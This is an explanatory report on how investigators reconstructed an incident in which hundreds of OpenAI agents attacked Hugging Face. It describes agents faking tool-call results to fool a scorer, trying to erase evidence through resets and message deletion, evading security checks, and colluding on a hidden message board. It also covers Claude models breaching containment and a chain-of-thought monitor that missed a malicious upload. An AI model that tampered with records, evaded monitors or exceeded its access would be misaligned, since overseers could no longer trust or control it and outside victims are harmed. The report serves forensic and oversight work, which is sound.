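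How much coverage investigators need depends on what they want to know. Records covering 30% of agents may be enough to describe something most agents did, if the selection was not badly skewed, but they are poor evidence that something never happened. If only one agent behaved in a certain way, there is a 70% chance that the records leave it out. If five did, the chance of missing all five is about 17% (0.7⁵). At 99% coverage, the chance of missing a lone agent is 1%.

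These figures assume that transcripts are missing at random, which was probably not true in this case. Some transcripts lacked their endings, where agents submit their answers. Wijk and colleagues noticed fewer signs of agents submitting their work than they expected, and thought the missing endings were part of the reason.

### Communication outside the board

A sample from the main message board misses communication that happened elsewhere. Agents had started another board in the package store about five hours before the main one, and they also hid messages in other parts of the store. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the store. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

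Some agents exchanged files entirely outside the store, through an external service or datasets on Hugging Face. The investigators used a classifier to search for such channels and concluded that these channels had probably carried a small minority of the relevant communication. But that search missed one channel inside the store, which was found only by another search, for attempts to delete messages. A sample of board messages also could not have shown how much attack code agents had stored in the shortened web links that outsiders decoded in September.

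Investigators could draw a second sample, at random, from the lines in the victim's logs that record the intruder's actions, and look for the matching tool calls in the developer's transcripts. This would test whether the transcripts cover the attack itself, including the actions of agents that never posted a message.

A victim can also overestimate how complete its own record is. In its first notice, Hugging Face said it had analysed the "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. Its later timeline, quoted by Schneier on Security, more cautiously described about 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover". The company had relied on logs from the rented machine, but the agents did not always go through that machine. OpenAI describes a private file that the agents downloaded twice on 12 July, once through the rented machine and once through the package store. The download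 through the package store would have left a trace in Hugging Face's own logs but probably not in the rented machine's.

### Altered tool calls

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls whose record did not match what had been run. The agents had worked out how to do this, hoping to fool the scorer they expected. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print one word, but the recorded result is another. The agent then notes in its chain of thought that the trick has worked.

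The true number is probably higher than 96. The investigators' first sweep for deception found no altered tool calls. They noticed some on their final visit, while following up an earlier sweep, and then ran a new sweep for tampering alone. Even that sweep missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

OpenAI's account differs from that of Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published their own. The accounts may differ because those logs are not the same as the transcripts OpenAI supplied, or because OpenAI meant that no agent had edited a stored log, which could still contain a false result. Whatever the explanation, Wijk and colleagues give a count and specific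 examples from transcripts they had read, so an investigator should assume that a transcript of this kind can contain false entries.

An entry can be false when written, or an agent can change a true entry later. All 96 transcripts contained entries that were false when written. Many agents also aimed to remove older entries to keep the scorer from noticing that they had already seen the calculated flag. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent succeeding.

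### Independent logs and protected storage

Investigators can detect a false entry by comparing it with a log from another machine. If a transcript records a request to a file server and the server's log has no record of it, one of the two is wrong or incomplete. One of OpenAI's agents used the same idea to check that the trick worked. It ran a command that should have created a file, then looked for the file and found none.

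The comparison works best for actions that affect another computer. When an agent runs a command inside its own virtual computer, the only other record may be on the same computer, where the agent can change it. Wijk and colleagues searched for altered entries mainly by having models read the transcripts. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 tool calls for them, so it apparently had separate records of at least some actions. Those records might also have shown whether the commands in the transcripts matched those that ran.

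Storing records where agents cannot reach them prevents agents from changing them later, but entries can still be false when first recorded. Agents often edited or deleted log files inside their own virtual computers, which did not affect the transcripts because OpenAI's systems recorded those separately. Some agents understood this, and one described the files it could reach as "Not source of truth".

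The message board had no such protection. Agents had administrator rights over the package store by 13 July, and by 19 July they had taken control of a machine underneath it. OpenAI made its copy the next day. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. They thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way but could not rule it out. With daily copies in storage that the agents could not write to, Wijk and colleagues could have compared each day's board with the next.

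Hugging Face faced a similar problem with the rented machine. The agents fully controlled their part of it and could have altered any logs kept there. The company could confirm individual actions by matching those logs with records from its own platform, but this would not have revealed an action missing from both.

Investigators can detect later changes to their own copies by computing a cryptographic hash of each file when they collect it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. If a hash computed later matches the original, it shows that the file has not been altered since collection, but not that it was accurate when collected.

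### Gaps after resets

A reset returned an agent's virtual computer and memory to an earlier point and erased the most recent part of its transcript. Any messages the agent had posted remained on the board. One reset erased the transcript record of the two sampled messages. The agent that sent them later found some of its own messages and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

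Wijk and colleagues estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. Their first calculation gave 7.5%, which they considered too high, but OpenAI redacted their reasons. The lower figure is consistent with the final tracing test, in which the investigators could not find the exact action behind 7% of messages. Resets were one of several causes.

These gaps look accidental. The resets came in waves that hit many agents at once, which suggests an infrastructure fault more than the actions of individual agents. But some agents had realised that a reset could remove evidence and tried to trigger one. The investigators found no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, though they acknowledged that a successful attempt might have erased its own record. They were still fairly confident that none had succeeded, because the agents had discussed their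 attempts on the board and reported repeated failures. They did find weak evidence that experiments with altering tool calls had unintentionally triggered some resets.

An investigator who finds a gap can check whether other agents lost records at the same time and whether the infrastructure logs show a fault. A gap is more suspicious if it affects only one agent and comes just after that agent did something it had reason to hide.

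### What "no evidence of tampering" means

Finding no tampering is reassuring only to the extent that the search could have detected it. Suppose an investigator initially sees a 10% chance that some agent altered its transcript extensively. If the search would detect such tampering 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would detect it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%. If the tampering would leave no trace in the records searched, the chance stays at 10%.

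Nobody knows how good the searches in the Hugging Face case were at finding subtle tampering, but they missed some crude tampering, which suggests they may have missed subtle tampering too. Wijk and colleagues rely partly on a different argument. The small tests they found were far less sophisticated than tampering that leaves no trace. If any agent had managed that, they would expect to have seen moderately sophisticated attempts as well. They also saw no messages announcing such a success, though they had not searched for them thoroughly.

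The argument is fairly strong here because the agents shared their techniques openly and wrote candidly in their chains of thought. It would be much weaker for an agent that worked alone, or for an operation whose human organisers wanted to mislead investigators. It also applies only up to 13 July. The agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems in the following week, and the investigators did not examine transcripts from that period.

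People can alter records too. OpenAI said the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of redaction. The tracing test offers some protection, because withholding a transcript would leave messages on the board that couldn't be traced to any transcript. But OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board, and the investigators had no copy from anyone else to compare it with. To conceal an agent completely, OpenAI would have had to remove that agent's messages from the board and remove or edit other agents' replies to them, which would be difficult to do without leaving inconsistencies.

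## Rebuilding the order of events from fragments

Even with complete and unaltered records, investigators still have to work out the order of events. In the Hugging Face case, they had coded fragments, transcripts without clock times, and logs from several companies that covered some of the same actions. To build a single timeline from such material, investigators decode it, remove duplicates, date each action, link it to an agent, group related actions, and compare the result with independent logs. They move back and forth between these steps because a mismatch with an outside log may show that a date was wrong.

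### Decoding

The message board limited the length of entries, so a single file could be split across many of them. Wijk and colleagues found that pieces of the 5,855 shared files took up 1,048,169 of the 1,200,597 entries, or 87%. If each file counts once, files make up only about 8% of what the agents posted, so counting entries greatly overstates how much of the board's use was file sharing.

To rebuild a file, the investigators' software collected entries whose names shared a prefix and contained a sequence number, put them in order and joined their contents. It then tried to decode the result and checked whether this produced a valid file. The check was necessary because the collection rules were deliberately broad and picked up many entries unrelated to files.

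The software decoded 4,489 files, or 77%. The other 1,366 were longer on average, with 314 surviving pieces compared with 138. Longer files have more chances to lose a piece. If one piece in a thousand goes missing at random, a file of 138 pieces survives intact 87% of the time, and a file of 314 pieces only 73% of the time. Most of the files were compressed archives, in which a gap usually makes everything after it unreadable. A timeline built from decoded files will therefore tend to leave out the largest ones.

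Hugging Face had to decode traffic that the agents had disguised by splitting data into pieces, compressing it, scrambling it with a key and passing it through ordinary public services. According to noze, which summarises the company's timeline, a plain text search of the logs found only a quarter as many secrets (such as passwords and access keys) as the company found after reproducing the key. A victim needs the full list to know which credentials to replace. If the company had relied on the text search alone, an intruder could have kept using any of the missing secrets that it did not replace as a precaution.

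### Duplicates and failed posts

One message can appear on the board, in the transcript of the agent that wrote it and in the transcripts of all the agents that read it, so it can be counted more than once. This happened when Wijk and colleagues built a second database of messages from the transcripts. For each context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once), a model picked out the five most important messages the agent had posted and the ten most important it had read. The database held about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, although the whole board held little more than 70,000 messages and files.

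The investigators thought they had counted 2–10% of messages twice, which would explain at most 11,000 of the 40,000 extra messages. They attributed a larger share to failed posts, such as messages that were too long. A timeline should record a failed post as an attempt, since it shows what the agent was trying to do, but not as communication, because no other agent could read it. Wijk and colleagues used the database to compare types of activity rather than to count messages, which is safer as long as duplicates and failures are spread fairly evenly across the types.

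### Dating actions between two clock readings

OpenAI told the investigators that it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct when individual actions happened. The investigators instead looked for moments when an agent happened to receive the current time, such as when it ran a command that prints the date or loaded a web page stamped with the time. Often an agent received the time only because it had accessed the internet without permission.

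A script extracted these readings and discarded any that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with the run's start and end times. The investigators then spread the entries between two readings evenly over the time between them, a method called linear interpolation. Suppose an agent saw the time at entries *a* and *b* of its transcript, and *T*(*a*) and *T*(*b*) are the times it saw. The estimate for an entry *k* between them is:

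*T*(*k*) = *T*(*a*) + (*k* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*) × (*T*(*b*) − *T*(*a*))

In an invented example, the time 14:00 appears at entry 400 of an agent's log and 14:12 appears at entry 460. Entry 425 is 25 entries into that 60-entry stretch, so its estimated time is 25/60 of the way through the 12 minutes, or 14:05.

The formula treats every step as equally long, which is often wrong. If one command shortly after entry 400 took eight of the 12 minutes, the other 59 steps took about four seconds each, and entry 425 happened at about 14:09:38. The estimate of 14:05 is then more than four and a half minutes early. But the two readings still place entry 425 between 14:00 and 14:12, so the estimate cannot be off by more than seven minutes.

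Actions before the first reading or after the last have a reading on only one side. For these, Wijk and colleagues extended the trend from nearby readings if at least four fit a straight line well. Otherwise they used the run's approximate start or end time. They sometimes also dated the early part of a run from the agent's first message on the board.

### How accurate the dates were

The investigators tested the method by hiding one clock reading at a time and estimating it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 readings, the median error was about 12 seconds. About 90% of the estimates were within a minute and 99.8% were within five minutes, leaving roughly 280 that were further off. The fifth-largest error was about 20 minutes, and the largest was about nine hours.

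These figures make the method look better than it is, because clock readings come in clusters. When an agent checks the time repeatedly, each reading is easy to estimate from the others. The test hardly covers the actions that are hard to date, which lie in long stretches without a clock reading or near the start or end of a run. A more demanding test would hide all the readings from a whole hour and then estimate the ones in the middle.

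OpenAI looked up 20 exact times for the investigators, which allowed a smaller check. Ten were for clock readings, which were right to within a few seconds. The other ten were for actions between readings, and the interpolated times for these were right to within a few minutes. That is encouraging, but even if 26% of interpolated times were bad, a sample of ten would contain no bad ones one time in 20. The investigators expected most errors to be small and warned that some estimates could be off by hours.

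An error of a few minutes makes little difference to a graph of messages per hour, but it matters a great deal when two agents did the same thing within minutes of each other and the investigator wants to know which was first.

### Times from other sources

Every entry in the copy of the message board has a creation time, which is when the message was posted. Another agent could not have read the message before then, so if interpolation puts the reading earlier, the interpolated time must be wrong.

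Agents also seem to have written times into their messages. One message announcing a new mailbox, created at 21:13 UTC on 9 July, includes the string "OS2113". The name of an entry from an automated log includes what looks like a Unix timestamp for 20:59:38 UTC on 11 July. Such times are only as reliable as the agent's clock, but they survive when somebody copies the message elsewhere.

Outsiders sometimes hold dated copies too. HiddenLayer collected items from the agents' public repositories, and its monitoring system had recorded their upload times, which spanned a little over eight hours. If one of these items is a stolen file, the theft must have happened by the time it was uploaded.

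### Linking actions to agents

Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they concluded that it usually did. Names were still easy to confuse because agents often named themselves after their task. Agents working on the same task could have names that differed by a single letter, such as 23619B, 23619E and 23619F.

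After one agent accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July, agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers verify that two messages came from the holder of the same key. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. Investigators can also verify these signatures, but they cover less than 1% of the messages on the board, and a valid signature doesn't show which transcript belongs to the key's holder.

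Hugging Face had no transcripts or names. Schneier on Security quotes a summary of its timeline that refers to "the agent", although about 700 agents took part. In such a record, several agents trying different approaches at once can look like a single intruder switching between them.

### Grouping actions into clusters

Hugging Face grouped its 17,613 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters, an average of 2.8 actions each, and sorted the activity into nine phases and two stages. Each cluster contains actions that make sense only together. If an agent requests a file, is refused, tries two other passwords and then succeeds, the log has four lines, but the timeline can show a single event in which the agent opened the file on its fourth attempt. Investigators keep the four lines in case somebody questions the summary.

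Grouping actions by time alone would not have worked in this case, because the timeline would have had the least detail on the busiest day of the attack. Suppose a new cluster started whenever more than a minute passed without an action, and actions arrived at random. The 1,135 actions on 10 July, which were 76 seconds apart on average, would form about 516 clusters of about two actions each. The 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, would form only about 37 clusters, averaging more than 200 actions each.

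Investigators can avoid this by also requiring that the actions in a cluster have the same target or use a similar command. But when many agents share one machine, two of them may be working on the same target without knowing about each other. If a cluster combines their actions, investigators could infer a plan that neither agent had. Using smaller clusters reduces this risk but leaves investigators with more clusters to read.

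### Matching with independent logs

Two machines' clocks rarely agree exactly. Investigators who match logs, as Hugging Face did with those from the rented machine, therefore usually start with events they can clearly identify in both logs, such as a request for a page with a unique name. If the sender's log records the request at 14:07:29 and the receiver's records it at 14:07:31, the difference is two seconds. Investigators can use the median difference over many such pairs to correct all the other entries.

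After the correction, investigators look for pairs that agree in both time and content. Comparing content is essential when activity is dense. On 11 July, the average half-minute contained between two and three recovered actions, so matching by time alone would often have picked the wrong one.

Whole timelines can be compared in the same way. The table lists the times, in UTC, that three accounts give for five important events. The last column relies on noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline.

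| Event | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Hugging Face, from noze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main message board begins | 8 July, 16:01 (first write) | 8 July, about 23:00 (first message) | not given |
| Agents first run commands on the rented machine | 9 July, 08:30 | 9 July, morning | 9 July, 04:01 |
| An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 10 July, about 09:40 | not given |
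| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, about 04:40 | not given |
| Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 July, about 16:00 | not given |

The accounts agree to within minutes on when the last three events happened. They are not fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues used both companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack. Accounts that agree on the time can also still differ on what happened. For 10 July, OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

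The seven-hour difference over the message board probably comes from dating different events rather than from an error. OpenAI seems to have dated the first entry of any kind, while Wijk and colleagues dated the first one meant for other agents. Wijk and colleagues describe how the agent that started the board discovered that it could create entries there, tested this, and posted its first message about seven hours later. That puts the discovery at around 16:00, almost exactly when OpenAI records the first write.

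The difference over the rented machine is harder to resolve. Hugging Face's time is four and a half hours earlier than OpenAI's. The earlier time is plausible because OpenAI's own timeline shows agents sharing full instructions for breaking into the machine at 03:32, half an hour before Hugging Face's time. Hugging Face also had logs from the machine itself. The true beginning may be earlier than the first event investigators found, but it cannot be later. So when two credible records disagree about when something first happened, the earlier one is usually the better guide, provided that the agents really did carry out the recorded action.

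### Separating effects from attempts

A log of commands can make an attack look much more destructive than it was. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agents had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. An analyst searching the log for commands that delete or shut down machines would find them, even though they had changed nothing.

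In other cases, investigators need evidence from the system the agents were trying to affect. The agents had read an internal Hugging Face database, and the commands alone could not show how much they had taken. According to noze, the company used network flow logs, which record how much data passes between machines, to rule out bulk copying. These logs don't contain the data itself, but they put an upper limit on the amount that left.

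An action can also succeed without having the effect the agents wanted. OpenAI confirmed that agents had replaced a trusted software image in its package store with one they controlled, but it found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement. A timeline needs separate entries for the attempt, the successful swap and the lack of evidence that the replacement ran, or a reader may assume that the plan worked.

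Checking what remains on a system can miss actions that were later reversed. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches in its code, but OpenAI reports that agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change to it, and that the branch containing the change was later deleted. Both reports can be accurate if the review examined the code after the branch was deleted.

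The agents' own reports were sometimes wrong. Some agents set up scripts to post an alarm to the board when the scorer read their flag file after they had submitted their work. Several then set off the alarm by opening the file themselves and had to apologise to the other agents. Wijk and colleagues identified 351 messages that looked like these alarms and expected most to be false, but they could not tell from the wording which were real. The best evidence is the order of events, since a real alarm must come after the agent has submitted its work.

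### Mistakes about who started what

If two estimated times could each be off by five minutes, their order is certain only when they are more than ten minutes apart. Near the end of a transcript, where an estimate may be off by hours, even a long gap may not establish the order.

Errors in the estimated times could change the history of the altered tool calls. On the afternoon of 9 July, an agent announced on the board that it had altered a recorded result, and it shared a method that other agents copied. The estimated times suggest that at least three agents had already done the same thing somewhat earlier, which would mean that several agents invented the trick independently. If those times are too early, the three may have copied it instead. One of the three stopped running about 22 seconds after its success, so its alteration is at the very end of its transcript, where dates are least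 reliable. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that inaccurate times might explain the apparent earlier cases. They had already rejected another case, which their method dated to before the board existed.

The origin of the calculated flags is uncertain for a similar reason. An agent suggested the method on the main board within an hour of the first message there. Messages about it also appeared on the older board, but the investigators don't know when. The idea may have spread in either direction, depending on which board's messages came first.

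An agent's account of the order of events can also be wrong. When other agents began posting on the main board, the agent that had started it reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. An investigator who had only that agent's transcript might have agreed. The board's records show that this agent posted first and that the others posted after finding the board.

Even a correct order of events does not prove that one agent influenced another. An agent created the first known mailbox on the board on the evening of 9 July, and a second agent created one about five hours later. Wijk and colleagues believe the second agent had the idea independently, because it treated a mailbox as something new in its chain of thought. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent inspected a seven-minute-old mailbox, reasoned that it would adopt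 the convention, and made its own.

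## Searching transcripts that are too long to read

A timeline shows when agents acted. To learn what the agents were doing, investigators need to find the relevant passages in transcripts that would take one person decades to read. They can search for particular words, read a random sample, have a model check every part for a chosen behaviour, or have analysis agents look for anything interesting. Wijk and colleagues used all four methods at OpenAI.

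### Keyword search

Keyword search is cheap and exact, and repeating a search on the same data gives the same result. Wijk and colleagues used it to find when each agent first reached the message board and to sort the board's 1.2 million entries by type. Agents often began a message with a label such as "ASK", "HOLD" or "RESULT". The investigators searched for these labels and found 19,327 questions and requests and 3,854 messages that coordinated work.

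The search left 81,751 entries unsorted, more than half of those it had not identified as parts of files. Most looked like pieces of files in unfamiliar formats, but the investigators believed a few thousand were real messages. They also expected to have missed many automated logs, because agents often made up a new format for each logging system they built.

Investigators have to know the agents' vocabulary before they can search for it. Agents that had seen the calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would disqualify them for it. A search for "cheat" or "disqualified" could miss these passages. Searching for "poison" would find them, along with at least one message about loading altered software into a cache.

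### Random reading

Investigators can use a random sample to estimate how common something is without knowing the agents' vocabulary. In 30 randomly chosen transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found nine agents that had received work originating with PHASEONE, the agent that organised much of the activity on the board. That is 30%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 17% to 48%. Although the range is wide, it shows that PHASEONE's influence reached well beyond a few close collaborators.

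Small samples often miss rare behaviour. If six of 1,300 transcripts contain it, a random sample of 30 has a 13% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, investigators would need to read about 510 transcripts.

Reading is also slow because, as Wijk and colleagues found, messages and snippets of reasoning are hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. They read some random passages, but analysis agents had picked out most of what they read.

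### Classifier sweeps

In a classifier sweep, a model reads everything, so investigators can find a behaviour even if it is rare and the agents describe it in unexpected words. Wijk and colleagues ran their sweeps with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in roughly these steps:

1. The investigators define a behaviour and, with help from AI, write a scale for rating how important or interesting each example is, from 1 to 5.
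2. The model reads every context window of every transcript with that definition in front of it.
3. For each window, the model lists the most relevant entries, if there are any. It explains what is happening in each one, assigns a subcategory where one applies, and gives a rating with its reasons.
4. An analysis agent reads the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, including some from each subcategory.
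5. The analysis agent returns to the transcripts for context. Sometimes it has another agent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it.
6. The analysis agent writes up how common and how serious the behaviour was, with the most notable examples. The investigators read this and check what they can.

The random sample in the fourth step protects against a bad rating scale. Investigators who saw only the top-rated entries would have little idea how typical those dramatic cases were, and they could miss a whole type of behaviour that the scale rated too low.

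The definition can change the result a great deal. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, though the investigators thought the model had applied the definition narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues developed eight sweeps on their second visit and four more on their third, when they ran all twelve on the full set of transcripts.

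| Behaviour sought | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | About 700 agents took part |
| Communicating outside the main message board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages on the board | Attempts but no successes; also revealed another channel |
| Hacking others as a step towards Hugging Face | No other major target apart from OpenAI, on a quick reading |
| Large joint projects | Mostly unread |
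| Team structures and coordination | Mostly unread |
| Helping other agents without clear benefit to the agent's own task | Many examples |
| Deceiving humans | Some examples, such as harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious code changes |
| Evading automated security checks | Mostly unread; a version run on the earlier 285 transcripts gave some examples |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts; follow-up work found 96 transcripts with altered tool calls |
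| Manipulating the chain of thought to fool the scorer | No evidence |
| Alerting humans | Three to six agents considered it; none did it |

Three of the sweeps used as much computing as the others, but the investigators had no time to read most of their results. They therefore had to rely mainly on other analysis to understand the large joint projects and team structures that were central to how the agents worked together.

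### Behaviour nobody asked about

A model running a sweep usually flags only what its instructions describe. On their second visit, Wijk and colleagues ran a sweep for agents trying to deceive humans or avoid detection by them. The agents that altered their tool calls were trying to fool an automated scorer, so the sweep could have missed them even if the model had followed its instructions perfectly. The investigators first noticed the altered calls in follow-up work.

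Sweeps can also turn up useful things by accident. While checking for agents that manipulated their chains of thought, the model found many that were reasoning about how to avoid seeing the calculated flag. But investigators can't rely on this. An empty result means that the model did not find the behaviour as defined, and is little evidence of whether similar behaviour occurred.

Open-ended analysis agents can fill some of these gaps. Wijk and colleagues told one to search all the transcripts for interesting phenomena. Many of its claims did not hold up, but it found some interesting conflicts between agents that no sweep had targeted. The instruction takes a minute to write, and most of the effort goes into checking each claim. The agent's choice of examples also gives no reliable idea of how common anything was.

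The methods therefore work best together. Investigators can use random reading and open-ended agents to learn what happened and what it was called in the transcripts, then run a sweep to see how widespread it was. Once they know an exact name or phrase, they can use a keyword search to trace it through the rest of the records.

### Why rare behaviour produces false alarms

Even a fairly accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the target behaviour is rare. Suppose that five of 1,300 transcripts contain an agent considering whether to alert a human, and that a classifier flags 80% of those five and 2% of the rest. It would flag about 30 transcripts, of which about 26 would be false alarms.

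| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Not marked | 1 | 1,269 | 1,270 |
| Total | 5 | 1,295 | 1,300 |

Only four of the 30 marked transcripts, or 13%, contain the behaviour. In general, if *p* is the share of transcripts with the behaviour, *s* the share of those that the classifier marks and *f* the share of the others that it marks by mistake, then the share of marks that are correct is:

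*sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If half of the transcripts contained the behaviour, the same classifier would be right about 98% of the time when it marked one.

False alarms increase when a model reads one context window at a time. If each transcript fills 20 windows, there are 26,000 windows, and a 2% error rate produces about 520 false alarms. The real sweep for agents alerting humans produced far fewer. It returned ten examples, of which three to six were genuine. With 26,000 windows, that would be one false alarm for every 3,700 to 6,500 windows. People can easily read ten examples, but those examples don't show how many genuine cases the model missed.

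Investigators can cut false alarms by having a model review the marked entries a second time. If the review removes 90% of the false alarms in the table and keeps 90% of the real cases, between three and four real cases and two or three false ones remain. The gain will be smaller if the same model does both passes, since it may repeat its mistakes.

Sometimes rebuilding systems takes less work than sorting real findings from false ones. In a post for SANS, a security training organisation, Rob T. Lee reports that Hugging Face's logs were full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Responders could not tell this code from real rootkits, so the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. This made the systems safe but did not show which of the suspicious files had been dangerous.

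### When models refuse the evidence

The records of an attack contain the attacker's commands and code, so a request to analyse them can look like a request for help with an attack. For this reason, commercial models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's attempted analysis in July. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact.

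Hugging Face complained that the safeguards had restricted its investigators but not the attacker. It did not yet know that the agents were OpenAI's, or that OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards for the test.

Wijk and colleagues had the same problem two weeks later, even though they were working in OpenAI's offices at its invitation. Filters for cyberattack content interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them unfiltered access to GPT-5.6 Sol. They called this access crucial. OpenAI also gave them a "rail-free" version of the model for some of the work.

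Providers have good reason to keep such filters on by default. They cannot simply believe a customer who claims to be a defender, because the operators behind GTG-1002 told Claude the same thing. The filters can also stop serious attacks. Wijk and colleagues thought OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions against Hugging Face. Anthropic tested the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model against three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, and found that the filters would have blocked all three. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and passed its feedback to the providers.

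A provider can reconcile the two needs by checking who the customer is and then lifting the filters, as OpenAI did for Wijk and colleagues. But they were three known people examining OpenAI's own records. A company that discovers an intruder on a weekend may not get the same permission in time. Lee advises testing a capable open-weight model beforehand as the fallback, rather than relying on an exception process.

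An open-weight model is most practical when the records are fairly short. Suppose a company's machines can process 10,000 tokens a second. Hugging Face's log, generously estimated at 18 million tokens, would take half an hour. One pass over the transcripts at OpenAI, assumed to total 3.9 billion tokens, would take four and a half days, and twelve passes would take 54 days. For collections of that size, investigators are likely to need a provider's computing power, and therefore its permission to submit the material.

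The choice of model also affects how far investigators can trust the results. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time.

### Transcript-analysis tools

On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues used analysis agents to build software for navigating the transcripts and marking key events. Docent, a tool from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, now offers much of this ready-made. The user describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and a model searches a set of transcripts for it. The user can then group the matches and open the original passages.

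Inspect Scout is an open-source tool associated with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its users write "scanners", which can search transcripts for fixed text patterns or have a model read them for meaning. Scout can divide transcripts too long for one context window. Users can also compare a scanner's answers with human-labelled examples.

Such tools save investigators from having to write search software during an emergency, if they can convert the transcripts into a format the tools accept. Investigators still have to choose the questions and read the answers.

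### Anthropic's searches of past runs

After one incident, a developer may want to know whether its agents have done something similar before. This search is harder because nobody knows which runs to examine. Anthropic's first attempt at such a search missed an incident.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to outside systems. Each time, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. To disclose quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found more runs with internet access that this search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January.

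Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to security. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those.

Searching in two stages makes sense when the target is this rare. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched. If a model wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, reviewing all 481 million would produce 481,000 false alarms, compared with 9,200 from reviewing only the 9.2 million selected by the first stage. However, the model never reviews the transcripts that the first stage excludes, so it can't catch any incidents among them.

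The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others that were as bad or worse. This is encouraging, but by the Wilson method it is consistent with a search that catches only 51% of such incidents. The test was also fairly easy, because Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search.

Searching tool outputs for public network addresses can provide evidence of internet access even when the agent's explanations are mistaken. Anthropic separately tested monitors that read models' chains of thought for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the incident that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

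What a search result means also depends on the purpose of the search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a narrower check of recent tests of unreleased models. Automated monitors found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software, the walled-off environment for tests. They did find that models had exploited set-up mistakes, but none of these had led to a break-in to outside systems.

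In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, which it grouped into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

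Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that the cases had done minimal harm and were much less serious than the four earlier incidents. They are therefore consistent with the September result, which ruled out only incidents of similar or greater severity and did not show that Claude had done nothing else wrong.

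### How OpenAI's list reached 19 cases

OpenAI's list grew through its own searches and outsiders' discoveries. By the end of July, its review of the Hugging Face incident had found more cases of agents breaching containment during internal tests, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, which cites Reuters.

OpenAI did not publish every incident it knew about. In early September, outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that its agents had reportedly made to DseWiki, a German-language coding site, starting in mid-May. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers saw signs that OpenAI staff had probably noticed the activity and stopped it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI also acknowledged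 needing standards for when and how to disclose such incidents.

Outsiders could find some of this activity because the agents had left traces on public websites. Another Fortune article (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more sites. It also linked some of the activity to Vanderbilt University, whose public statistics page showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news address. Anyone could read the contents of those requests, which included one user's access key and the agents' queries for FBI crime data.

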